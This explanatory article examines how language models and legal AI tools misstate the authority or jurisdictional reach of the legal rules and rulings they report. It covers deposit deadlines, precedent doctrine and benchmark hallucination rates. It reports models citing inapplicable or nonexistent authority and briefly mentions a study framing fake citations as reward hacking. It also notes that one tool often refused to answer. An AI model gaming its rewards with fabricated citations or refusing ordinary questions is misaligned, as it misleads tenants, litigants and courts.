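# Whether language models track the authority and jurisdictional reach of the claims they report

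## What does it mean to get a claim right but its authority or reach wrong?

People ask chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, about rent, custody and traffic fines as well as science and medicine. Many of the answers report what somebody else established, such as a rule passed by a legislature, a court's decision or a research group's finding. Such a report can mislead even when its central fact is right. The model may present one judge's ruling as settled law, or one state's deadline as the national deadline.

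A scope error is a claim that gets the content right but misstates its authority level or reach. Authority level is the force a statement has because of who issued it and in what form. Reach is the places, courts and people it applies to. The clearest examples are in law, because legal systems write both down.

### The parts of a reported claim

When a tenant in California moves out, the landlord has 21 calendar days to return the deposit, or whatever remains of it with an itemized statement of the deductions. The rule is in section 1950.5(h)(1) of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 414*. That text includes an October 2025 amendment that changed how landlords must pay the money back but did not change the 21-day deadline.

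A full report of the rule has four parts:

- **What is said.** The landlord must return the deposit, less itemized deductions, within 21 days.
- **Who said it, and with what force.** The California legislature said it in a statute, so landlords have to comply. California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* gives the same 21 days, but a guide only explains the law. The content is identical and the authority level is lower.
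- **Where it applies, and to whom.** It applies in California, and only to residential property that the tenant lives in. Somebody who rents a shop cannot rely on it.
- **When it held.** Deadlines change. Alabama landlords had 35 days in the version of the state code in Justia's *Section 35-9A-201 Security deposits; prepaid rent* (2009), and they have 60 in the later version in FindLaw's *Security Deposits; Prepaid Rent*.

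The date matters even for the California rule, whose deadline has not changed. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked a language model about a late deposit in Los Angeles. The model gave the correct deadline, 21 days, and cited subdivision (g)(1). The lawyers who marked the answer recorded a minor error, because the rule is in (h)(1) and (g)(1) is about something else. But an older copy of the statute, Santa Clara County Superior Court's *California Civil Code 1950.5*, has the 21-day rule at (g)(1). The model had probably learned the old numbering, in which case its citation was right for an earlier date.

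### Scope errors and their neighbours

The same 21 days can turn up in several kinds of faulty sentence, and only some of them are scope errors.

| Reported sentence | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Under section 1950.5 of its Civil Code, California gives residential landlords 21 days to return a deposit, less itemized deductions. | Nothing |
| US law gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit. | Scope error: reach overstated |
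| Some California landlords have a custom of returning deposits within 21 days. | Scope error: force understated |
| The California Deposit Fairness Act of 2011 gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit. | Fabrication: no such act exists |
| Section 1161 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit. | Misattribution: the section is real, but it deals with eviction |
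| California gives landlords 90 days to return a deposit. | Plain falsehood: the number is wrong |

One way to tell these errors apart is by what an editor would have to change. In the second and third sentences, the editor can keep the 21 days and correct the place or the legal force. The sentences citing the fabricated act and the eviction statute need a different source, and the last sentence needs a different number. The same test works for errors about time. A sentence that presents a repealed rule as current law misstates its authority level, since a repealed rule has no legal force, and the editor corrects it by adding the date.

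"US law gives landlords 21 days" is false, but this kind of error is worth naming separately because the model has the fact but has lost its limits. That is a different fault from not having the fact, and it probably needs a different fix. The custom sentence is a stronger reason to keep the category, because it may be literally true, since some California landlords surely do return deposits within 21 days out of habit. It still misleads readers by leaving out that landlords have no choice.

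It is not always clear whether a model has mistaken a claim's reach or the claim itself. Texas landlords must refund a deposit by the 30th day, according to Justia's *Section 92.103. Obligation to Refund* (2024). If a model tells a Californian that the limit is 30 days, it may have applied the Texas rule to the wrong state or it may have guessed. Readers can't tell which from the sentence alone, but a citation to the Texas Property Code would show that the model had applied the Texas rule.

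Scope errors also overlap with misattribution. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call an answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets its source or cites one that does not apply. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. An answer that cites a California statute for a New York tenancy is misgrounded because of a scope error. An answer can also be misgrounded without a scope error, as when it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. A published hallucination rate can therefore include scope errors without showing how many.

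In statements that Magesh and colleagues collected, some companies use "hallucination" only for sources that do not exist. Under that narrower definition, none of the scope errors in the table would count as hallucinations.

### How a language model comes to write such a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. Developers then train the model further to give useful answers.

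This procedure doesn't label each fact with its authority or jurisdiction. If the model tracks these, it has learned them from the surrounding text, which often omits them. A law firm in Sacramento may well write "your landlord has 21 days" on its website without naming the state, because its readers live in California. Such omissions could plausibly lead a model to overstate a claim's reach, though it is hard to trace any single error to the pages that caused it.

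In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, and answering without retrieval to a closed-book one. Retrieval clearly helps with the deposit question because the model can draw on the text of section 1950.5 instead of a compressed memory of it.

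However, the search is weak here because most retrieval systems pick documents by how closely their text resembles the question, and deposit statutes resemble each other. Nearly all mention a landlord, a tenant, an itemized list and a number of days. Magesh and colleagues point out that relevance in law also depends on the date and on jurisdiction (the territory or legal system with its own rules and courts). They add that a model may have seen far more text about a general rule than about its exception, and may stick to the general rule even when the search finds the exception.

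### Why common checks miss these errors

Researchers measure models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different models are tested the same way. The gold label is the answer that the benchmark's makers accept as correct for an item, usually after experts have agreed on it.

If the gold label for the deposit question is "21 days", the answer "US law gives landlords 21 days" gets full marks because the number matches. To catch the error, the label would have to include the state, the kind of source and the date. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) call for this in legal benchmarks generally and note that the same answer can deserve a different label when the jurisdiction or the date changes. Such a label should capture what they call warrant, the relation between a claim and an authority that exists, applies, is current,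 has the stated status and supports the claim.

Appeal deadlines illustrate the problem. A user who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The model applied the rule to a case it does not cover, and checking that the rule exists and sets a 30-day deadline would not reveal the error.

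Checking whether a cited source exists can mostly be automated with a lookup, but this catches few errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations from 15 models and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that did not exist. A lookup would have flagged only the last group. Curran and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from late 2024, where 0.5% of answers named a law that did not exist and 54% contained some error about the law they named. Neither study separates errors of authority or reach from other mismatches, so the figures don't show what share of the missed errors are of this kind.

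*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, had the same limit. Its automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers added a second model with web search to review the doubtful cases, but that model never re-examined a citation that the first stage had confirmed as real. This design is sensible for counting fabrications, but it would let through every real source that a model had cited for more than it supports.

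Even checks that test more than whether a citation exists tend not to cover scope. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, drew up a list of five error types from real court filings: cases that do not exist, case names that do not match the reference, wrong page numbers, misquotations, and cases that do not support the stated point. None of the five is specifically for errors about a source's rank or where it applies. To create an example of the fifth type, they changed a statement about "these rules" into one about "any private policies". This changes the statement's reach, but they classified it as misrepresented content.

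*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, comes closer to testing for this kind of error. It scores each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim. The third score exists because a report can describe a rule accurately but then cite it for a stronger claim than the source supports.

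Human readers have trouble too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reproduces an error from a court filing that correctly cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but quoted a holding that did not appear in the opinion. This error is harder to spot than an invented case because someone has to read the opinion. A scope error can be harder still, because the reader may find the words exactly where the citation points and must then know how much authority the source has in the relevant court or state.

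### Who is harmed

Suppose a tenant in New York asks a chatbot about a deposit and gets the 21-day answer. *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*, a section of law published by the New York State Senate, gives landlords 14 days, and a landlord who misses that deadline loses any right to keep part of the deposit. If the landlord returns half the money with a list of deductions on day 18, the tenant will think the landlord was on time, when the tenant is actually owed the full deposit. A New York landlord who trusts the same answer and waits past day 14 loses deductions that would have been lawful a few days earlier.

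The error has the opposite effect in Alabama, where the limit is 60 days. A tenant who believes it is 21 days may threaten or even sue a landlord who has done nothing wrong.

Understating the rule's force harms tenants inside California. A tenant who hears that prompt repayment is a custom of some landlords has little reason to insist on it. That tenant may never learn that, according to the California Courts guide, a small claims judge can award the deposit plus twice its amount in damages if the landlord kept it in bad faith.

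Similarly, a legal brief may present a ruling from another state as binding authority, meaning the court must follow it, when the court is free to ignore it. If nobody notices, the judge may feel bound by a rule that has no force there. American lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they cite, but Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, which are easier to find than real citations whose authority is misstated. When the filer does not check, opposing counsel, clerks and judges have to.

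People without a lawyer are the most exposed. They often lack access to the commercial databases that show a ruling's status, and they may not know to check it. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The study found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, a chatbot's answer may be the only advice they get.

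### What a model writes and what it represents

All of this concerns the model's outputs. Anyone with those outputs and a law library can study whether they get authority and reach right. Whether the model represents authority and reach internally is a separate question that requires other tools.

To test whether a model tracks a claim's authority, researchers usually train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. The probe learns to separate sentences whose status the researchers already know, such as those from statutes and blog posts, using only the activations. If it also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about the difference, or about something that goes along with it, such as formal wording. This does not prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

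A model's reply may not show whether it tracks where a rule applies. One model might have the information that the 21-day rule is Californian and still leave the state out of its reply. Another might write "in California" only because the phrase appeared in a retrieved document, with no general grasp of which rules apply only within one state. Better instructions or further training might get the first model to use the information it already has. The second would need to be given each source's jurisdiction and level of authority.

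## How does the law decide which statements bind, and where?

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, courts have to follow certain earlier decisions even when the judges think them wrong. Lawyers call this the doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis*. It determines how much force a ruling has and which courts must follow it, so it is the starting point for checking whether a chatbot has overstated a case.

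### Why courts follow rulings they disagree with

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, Grant Lamond distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances behind it, such as who the judges were and what evidence they had, give good reason to believe the judges got the law right. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law what it is. Common-law precedents have practical authority, so a later court can't avoid following one just by showing that the earlier judges made a mistake.

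Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, calls authority "content-independent", meaning that the reason to obey a directive is its source. His everyday example is the parent who runs out of arguments and says "Because I said so!" His legal example is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court let consumers sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract. Cardozo had to argue for that conclusion, but afterwards the fact that he had reached it was reason enough for judges in New York's lower courts to follow it. No judge would have had to follow a law professor who defended the same rule in the same words, or even with better arguments.

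Most court decisions create no precedent. As Lamond points out, the parties usually agree on the law and disagree about what happened, and the court only has to decide whose story to believe. A precedent comes from a case where the law was in dispute.

### Which part of a ruling binds

Even when a judgment is binding, later courts only have to follow its holding (in England, the *ratio decidendi*), which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to resolve. Other remarks are dicta, which later courts may ignore.

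In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who accepts it in good faith and pays nothing. The court rules that the recipient must return it. If the judge adds that a buyer who paid a fair price could have kept it, the remark is dicta, because nobody in the case had paid. A model that reports the remark as the court's holding gets its authority wrong, even if it quotes the judgment accurately.

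Judges rarely label their holdings, and it can be hard to tell how broadly a holding applies. In one British case, somebody fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle containing a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The holding might cover only drinks, or anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lawyers choose between these readings by looking at the court's reasoning and earlier cases, but sometimes the answer stays unclear.

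A later court can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose the next recipient of trust property has already used it as security for a loan. The court may let that person keep the property, provided that the narrower rule it adopts would still produce the precedent's result on the precedent's facts. Lower courts may distinguish the decisions of higher courts, although they can't overrule them.

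Philosophers disagree about what a precedent is, given that later courts can distinguish it. Lamond attributes to Joseph Raz and others the view that a precedent lays down a rule, which later courts have a limited power to modify. He objects that lawyers don't think distinguishing changes the law, and that it is odd to let every lower court narrow a higher court's rules. He prefers to treat a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must accept as correct. On either view, later courts can recognize exceptions that the first court never mentioned, so an answer that presents a holding as exceptionless probably overstates its reach.

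Appeal courts have several judges, and whether a statement binds also depends on how they vote. An opinion joined by more than half of them is the opinion of the court. A dissent, written by a judge who would have decided the case the other way, binds nobody. When a majority agrees on who wins but not on why, the opinion with the most support is only a plurality opinion. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court said that the holding in such a case is the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds.

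In *Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988), four justices wrote that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 16. Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote to vacate the death sentence, but only because Oklahoma's death penalty law set no minimum age. A reader could easily mistake the plurality's view for a holding and report that the Supreme Court ruled all such executions unconstitutional.

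Federal appeals courts also choose which of their decisions will be precedents. At the time of *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), about a fifth of federal appeals decisions nationally were published as binding opinions. The rest were called "unpublished", although anyone with access to the main legal databases could read them. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not discipline him for citing an unpublished decision in a brief. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the court, compared such a decision to a letter to parties who already know the facts, because judges do not word it to govern other cases. A later federal rule stopped appeals courts from banning such citations but, as Schauer notes, still lets them deny unpublished decisions any precedential effect.

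### Which courts have to follow it

Precedent works vertically, from higher courts to lower ones, and horizontally, when a court follows its own earlier decisions. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a handout for law students at Georgetown, gives the vertical rule for the federal courts. A court must follow the higher courts that cover its location. The 94 federal district courts hold trials. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, and the Federal Circuit, which hears specialized appeals. The Supreme Court is above them all. A district judge in North Carolina must follow the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court. Sixth Circuit decisions, which bind district judges in Ohio, are only persuasive authority in North Carolina.

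The circuits have equal rank, so none binds another. Kozinski describes this as a policy choice with a benefit, since several courts can try different answers before the Supreme Court picks one. The circuits' boundaries can also change, because Congress draws them by statute. When Congress split the old Fifth Circuit, the new Eleventh Circuit started with no law of its own and voted to adopt the old court's decisions as binding. The Tenth Circuit, which was carved out of the Eighth, never chose to adopt the Eighth's decisions in this way.

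Within a circuit, three judges usually hear each appeal. The first panel to publish an opinion on a question binds every later panel and the circuit's district courts. Only the Supreme Court or the circuit sitting *en banc*, normally with all its active judges, can overrule it. Kozinski concedes that this gives a lot of weight to whichever case happens to come first, even if the lawyers argued it badly.

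A federal district judge's ruling has the narrowest reach. It binds the parties, but it is not a precedent that other judges must follow, or even the same judge in a different case. The Supreme Court stated this rule in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), which the legal research company Alexi reproduces. Prosecutors in Kansas defended a phone search by citing one federal trial decision from 2007. In an opinion posted by Kansas Courts, the judges replied that a single federal trial judge's decision was not binding precedent.

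Judges themselves have made the opposite mistake, a scope error in which they gave a real source more force than it had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010), a post on a blog run by law professors, identifies an Ohio federal trial court that declared itself bound by its own earlier judgments. The Ohio court cited a 1927 case in which the court had spoken only of "comity", or courtesy between judges, and had departed from the earlier decision anyway.

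State courts form separate systems with different structures. New York's Court of Appeals is the state's highest court, while Virginia's is an intermediate one. In Florida, a decision from one appellate district could bind every trial court in the state, as the court in *Willis v. State* explained when discussing a ruling on phone searches. In California, one appellate district need not follow another, as the Ninth Circuit (1996) told a defendant who had relied on a decision from the wrong district.

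### When the state court outranks the federal one

According to Wayne and colleagues, federal district and circuit courts don't bind the state courts in their own territory. The US Supreme Court does bind state courts, but only on federal law. A state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of that state's own law.

The leading case is *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). A train injured Harry Tompkins as he walked beside the track in Pennsylvania, and he sued the railroad in a federal court in New York. The railroad argued that under Pennsylvania law he was a trespasser to whom it owed little care. Tompkins wanted the court to apply its own view of the general law, which was more favorable to him, as federal courts had done for nearly a century. The Supreme Court ended that practice. It ruled that federal courts must apply state law as the state's legislature or highest court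 has declared it, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress governs.

If the California Supreme Court interprets the 21-day deposit rule, a federal appeals court has to accept its reading. If the state's highest court has not ruled on the question, federal judges try to predict what it would say, and California's judges can decide that the prediction was wrong. A model can easily get this wrong because the federal court sounds more senior. The handout recommends asking separately which court is hearing the case and whose law is at issue.

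### How a ruling loses its force

A precedent stands until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Higher courts can overrule the decisions of lower ones, and many appeal courts can overrule their own, though they usually need a stronger reason than disagreement. Under the normal common-law rule, the change applies to past events as well as future ones.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lower Court Interpretations of Davis v. United States* (2013) discusses a search that was lawful under the usual reading of *New York v. Belton*. While the defendant's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court in effect overturned *Belton* in *Arizona v. Gant*. The new rule applied to his case and made the search illegal. But in *Davis v. United States* (2011) the Court let prosecutors use the evidence, because the officer had reasonably relied on appellate precedent that was binding at the time. An accurate account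 of *Belton* therefore needs a date, because the legality of the search depends on *Gant* but the reasonableness of the officer's conduct depends on the law at the time of the search.

*The Intercircuit Exclusionary Rule*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that when police search someone in one circuit and prosecutors bring the case in another, the trial court should judge the search by its own circuit's precedent. But to decide whether the officer relied on binding law, the court must also look at precedent from the place of the search.

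A ruling can also be defective from the start if the court disregarded a precedent that bound it, perhaps because nobody mentioned the case. English lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*, roughly "through lack of care". The court that made the error may later disregard its own decision, but lower courts must still follow it. In *Cassell v Broome*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Court of Appeal had to follow a House of Lords decision even if that decision was *per incuriam*.

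### England and the civil-law countries

England and Wales share a single Court of Appeal, rather than having regional circuits as the United States does. It normally has to follow its own past decisions and those of the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009. The Supreme Court can depart from its own past decisions. Kozinski traces the strictness of this system only to the nineteenth century, when England first acquired a clear hierarchy of courts and reliable printed reports of what judges had said. Before that, reporters sometimes left out cases they thought were wrongly decided, and judges treated a decision as evidence of the law rather than as law.

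In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Brazil, courts start from a code passed by the legislature. Earlier decisions can also matter, so Wayne and colleagues oversimplify when they write that civil-law courts take each case afresh. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes how the French law of civil wrongs, which covers accidents and other injuries, rested on five short articles of the Civil Code (renumbered in 2016). A French judgment had to cite at least one of them and would not mention earlier cases. Yet lawyers cited those cases to the court all the time, because courts had worked out what the five articles meant in a large body of decisions.

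French lawyers call a settled line of decisions *jurisprudence constante*. No single case in it binds later courts the way an American precedent would, but a lawyer who ignored the whole line would give bad advice. A model trained mostly on American law could give too much weight to one French ruling and too little to twenty that agree. Within the United States, Louisiana is an exception because its state law is a civil-law system.

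### Constitutions, statutes, regulations and guidance

Written rules are also ranked. *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority* (Griffin, 2018) describes the conventional American order as constitutions first, then legislation, then judicial opinions. A legislature can replace a judge-made rule by passing a statute, but a court can refuse to apply a statute that violates the constitution, and its interpretation of a statute binds the courts below it. The force of a judicial opinion therefore depends partly on what kind of law the court was interpreting.

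The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen explained the ranking by arguing that each norm gets its validity from a higher one, as de Martim (2026) summarizes in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a critique of the search systems behind legal AI tools. A US federal regulation is valid because a statute gave the agency power to make it, and the statute is valid because the Constitution gave Congress power to pass it. The chain has to end somewhere, and Kelsen ends it at a basic norm that lawyers presuppose.

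Guidance, such as the California Courts page on deposits, is outside this chain and usually creates no duties of its own, so departing from it, unlike breaking a regulation, may not break the law. It may still matter in practice, because officials tend to follow their own guidance and judges sometimes give weight to an agency's reading of a statute.

Kelsen's account also explains why repetition can't make a rule valid. De Martim pairs this account with H. L. A. Hart's rule of recognition, the test a legal system uses to identify its own law. A repealed deadline may still appear on thousands of websites and its replacement on only a few. The old deadline may therefore be more common in a model's training text, but the legislature's act has settled which one is law.

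A clause's legal effect can also depend on its position in a document. De Martim cites a clause in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that names "religious entities and temples of any cult". The clause has no legal effect without the article's opening words, which bar governments from taxing those entities and temples. A search system that retrieves only the clause misses both the rule and the governments it binds.

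### A formal definition

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, turn much of this doctrine into logic, as groundwork for checking software that predicts the outcomes of cases. They write *s* for the new case and *c* for the court deciding it, and *s′* and *c′* for an earlier case and its court. The earlier case is a potentially binding precedent for outcome *o* when it meets four conditions:

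- *f(s′) = o*: the earlier court decided for *o*, which is either the plaintiff or the defendant.
- *s′ R s*: the earlier case is relevant to the new one.
- *s′ <ₜ s*: the earlier case came strictly first.
- *c′ B c*: the earlier court has binding authority over the court deciding now.

The paper does not fix a definition of relevance, because theorists define it in different ways. On one common definition, an earlier win for the plaintiff is relevant if the new case has every factor that helped that plaintiff and no extra factor that helps the defendant. The relation *B* lists which courts bind which, and it has to come from the legal system in question.

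This example uses three English courts: the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and a County Court, which hears civil trials. The Supreme Court binds the other two, and the Court of Appeal binds the County Court and itself, so *B* has four pairs. Each court has already decided the same legal question once, and it now comes up again.

| Earlier decision | If the new case is in the Supreme Court | If it is in the Court of Appeal | If it is in a County Court |
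|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2012, for the plaintiff | Not binding | Potentially binding | Potentially binding |
| Court of Appeal, 2018, for the defendant | Not binding | Potentially binding | Potentially binding |
| County Court, 2021, for the defendant | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

The text of the 2018 decision is the same across its row, but its status depends on which court is reading it. Authority is therefore a relation between a ruling and a forum, meaning the court or agency that will decide the question. Saying "this case is binding" without naming the forum is incomplete, like saying "the deadline is 21 days" without naming the state.

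The word "potentially" allows for exceptions. The Court of Appeal had no power to contradict the Supreme Court in 2018, so its decision was *per incuriam*, assuming the 2012 ruling was relevant to that case too. If the new case is in the Court of Appeal, the judges can discard the 2018 decision and follow the one from 2012. A County Court can't discard a higher court's decision, so it has two conflicting precedents. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by following the most recent decision of the highest court, which is again the 2012 ruling, so the plaintiff wins in either court.

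If the Supreme Court had overruled the 2012 decision in 2015, the 2018 decision would be proper and the defendant should win. The text of the 2018 decision is the same in both cases, so nobody could work out its status by reading it alone. The paper's method traces each precedent back through the decisions that bound it or could have overruled it, until there are none left to check.

The model simplifies the law by assuming that one court either binds another or doesn't. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, the UK Supreme Court treats its own decisions differently depending on how many of its judges are sitting. The model also leaves out decisions that a court may follow but doesn't have to.

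### Is persuasive authority really authority?

Lawyers call decisions that don't bind a court "persuasive authority," and Schauer argues that the phrase contradicts itself. A judge treats a decision as authority when she follows it because of who decided it, whether or not the reasoning convinces her. If she follows an Ohio decision only because its reasoning is convincing, she could have accepted the same argument from anyone. The usual textbook account says that courts use such decisions only when the reasoning convinces them, which would mean that persuasive authority is not authority.

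Schauer renames it "optional authority". He notices that courts often cite what "most courts" have held without discussing why. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, the Supreme Court pointed to the "overwhelming weight of international opinion" and said little about other countries' reasons. A judge may also defer to expertise. Judges elsewhere have long looked to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, on the regulation of stocks and bonds. A Tenth Circuit judge who doesn't trust their own grasp of the subject may follow the Second Circuit because of its expertise, much as a trial court relies on an expert witness. The judge is free not to defer, but one who does is still treating the Second Circuit as an authority.

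This seems right, and it means that sources that don't bind still differ in weight. Griffin argues that authority lies on a continuum, and that the usual split between binding and persuasive authority hides this. An author's standing can also count. Shecaira, writing on the use of legal scholarship, quotes the observation that a dissertation gains authority the moment its author becomes a professor of law. Even a vacated decision may keep some influence. Kozinski said that an Eighth Circuit opinion still had persuasive force after the full court vacated it, though he spent most of his own opinion arguing against it.

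A model can therefore overstate or understate a ruling's authority. It would be wrong to tell a lawyer in Denver, which is in the Tenth Circuit, that a Second Circuit securities ruling binds the court there, or that the ruling doesn't matter.

### Do precedents really constrain judges?

The legal realists, mostly American scholars in the early twentieth century, doubted that cited authorities decide cases. One of them, Karl Llewellyn, listed rules for interpreting statutes in opposing pairs, so that a lawyer could find one for either side. If some precedent exists for almost any conclusion, a judge can choose the result first and the citations afterwards. On that view, a ranking of sources describes how judges write their opinions but does little to explain why one side wins.

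Llewellyn himself limited the claim to hard appellate cases. People rarely pay for an appeal when the law is clear, so the cases scholars study are unusually open. Griffin quotes a 2005 study by Stefanie Lindquist and Frank Cross, which found that a binding precedent directly on point appears largely to determine how judges rule, though according to the study most important cases have no such precedent. Judges also follow decisions they openly dislike. In 1997 a Fifth Circuit judge complained that for the second time in his career he had to follow a Supreme Court opinion he believed was contrary to the Constitution.

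Neither side's evidence changes how to report a precedent correctly. "This decision binds the court" describes a duty, and it can be true even if a judge avoids following the decision. But it is a poor predictor of who will win when several precedents support different outcomes.

Doubt about whether precedent binds judges is strongest for the US Supreme Court. A district judge who ignores a precedent risks reversal, but no higher court can correct the Supreme Court for ignoring one of its own. Schauer asked in a 2007 article whether precedent had ever really mattered there. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, explains that for precedent to matter, the justices would have to treat an earlier decision as a reason in itself, regardless of how persuasive its argument is. That is hard to observe, because a justice who follows a precedent may also agree with it.

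## How often do legal AI tools misjudge the rank or applicability of a source?

A ruling's authority and reach depend on which court issued it, so a model that reports a ruling should at least be able to name the court. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 could do this. They sampled 5,000 published cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked which court had decided each one. GPT-4 made no mistakes on Supreme Court cases, but it named the wrong court for 49% of appeals court cases and 83% of trial court cases.

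Each question included the case's citation, which indicates the court's level because the three levels publish their decisions in different series of volumes. GPT-4 only had to pick the right court within that level. There is one Supreme Court, but there are 13 appeals courts and 94 district courts. GPT-4 did better on the lower courts than random guessing, which would be wrong about 92% of the time for appeals courts and 99% for district courts, but it still often misidentified the court and therefore where the ruling applied. A model that attributes a Sixth Circuit decision to the Fourth Circuit, for example, would treat a case that is binding in Ohio as only persuasive there.

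The study's 14 tasks also covered matters such as who wrote an opinion and what it held. Dahl and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal facts. On tasks whose answers the researchers could look up, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Every model's rate was lowest on Supreme Court cases and highest on trial court cases. Among the regional appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and, surprisingly, worst on the influential D.C. Circuit. These differences were modest, with average rates between roughly 68% and 76%.

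The models also did poorly when Dahl and colleagues asked them whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, with answers about as reliable as random guessing. Errors on Supreme Court cases fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth or so. That improvement is of little use to the public, because most people who go to court appear before a local trial judge.

### Commercial research tools in 2024

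The models in that study answered from memory. By then, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, were selling AI tools that search a legal database before answering, and both companies said this design dealt with hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues tested the claim with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before the main test, so they could not choose them based on how the tools performed.

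The researchers ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and on Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to another of its tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but granted access after the first results came out. The researchers tested that tool in late May.

Seventy questions depended on place or time. One asked whether, in the Sixth Circuit, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 80 were general research questions, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers marked every answer by hand. Another marker graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks and agreed with them 85% of the time.

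Their marking scheme counted an answer as a hallucination if it relied on a retrieved ruling from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it repeated that ruling faithfully. The usual standard in computer science is less strict about scope, and treats an answer as grounded if it matches the retrieved documents.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly cited answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI to about 20%. More than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete because it refused to answer, gave an irrelevant answer or cited nothing. It searches only explanatory articles written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and these articles are not binding on any court. The tools hallucinated slightly more often on questions about place or time than on general questions, but they made many errors on the general questions too.

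The researchers then looked for what contributed to each hallucinated answer. One of their categories, "inapplicable authority", covers answers that cite or discuss a document that doesn't apply, such as one that comes from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerns the wrong statute, or has been overruled. Multiplying this category's share of hallucinated answers by the hallucination rate gives a rough estimate of how often this problem affected a query.

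| Tool | Queries with a hallucinated answer | Hallucinated answers with inapplicable authority | Estimated share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | about 17% | 38% | 6.5% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 33% | 23% | 7.6% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | 34% | 5.8% |

Each estimate represents only 12 to 15 answers, too few to rank the tools on this kind of error.

The last column is an upper bound on the pure scope errors in this category, meaning answers that are wrong only about a source's authority or reach. Some answers in the category used the wrong source altogether. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about certain deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by describing a case about deadlines in the tax court. Correcting the rank or reach of that case would not make it relevant. The categories also overlap, because an answer could both cite an inapplicable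 case and get the law wrong, and the shares of the four categories add up to 119% for Lexis+ AI.

These percentages are also a poor guide to everyday use. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the companies claimed. They say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. The rate could be much lower for a lawyer who asks mostly routine questions, and it might be higher for one who mainly researches disagreements between circuits.

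### Which mistakes were pure scope errors?

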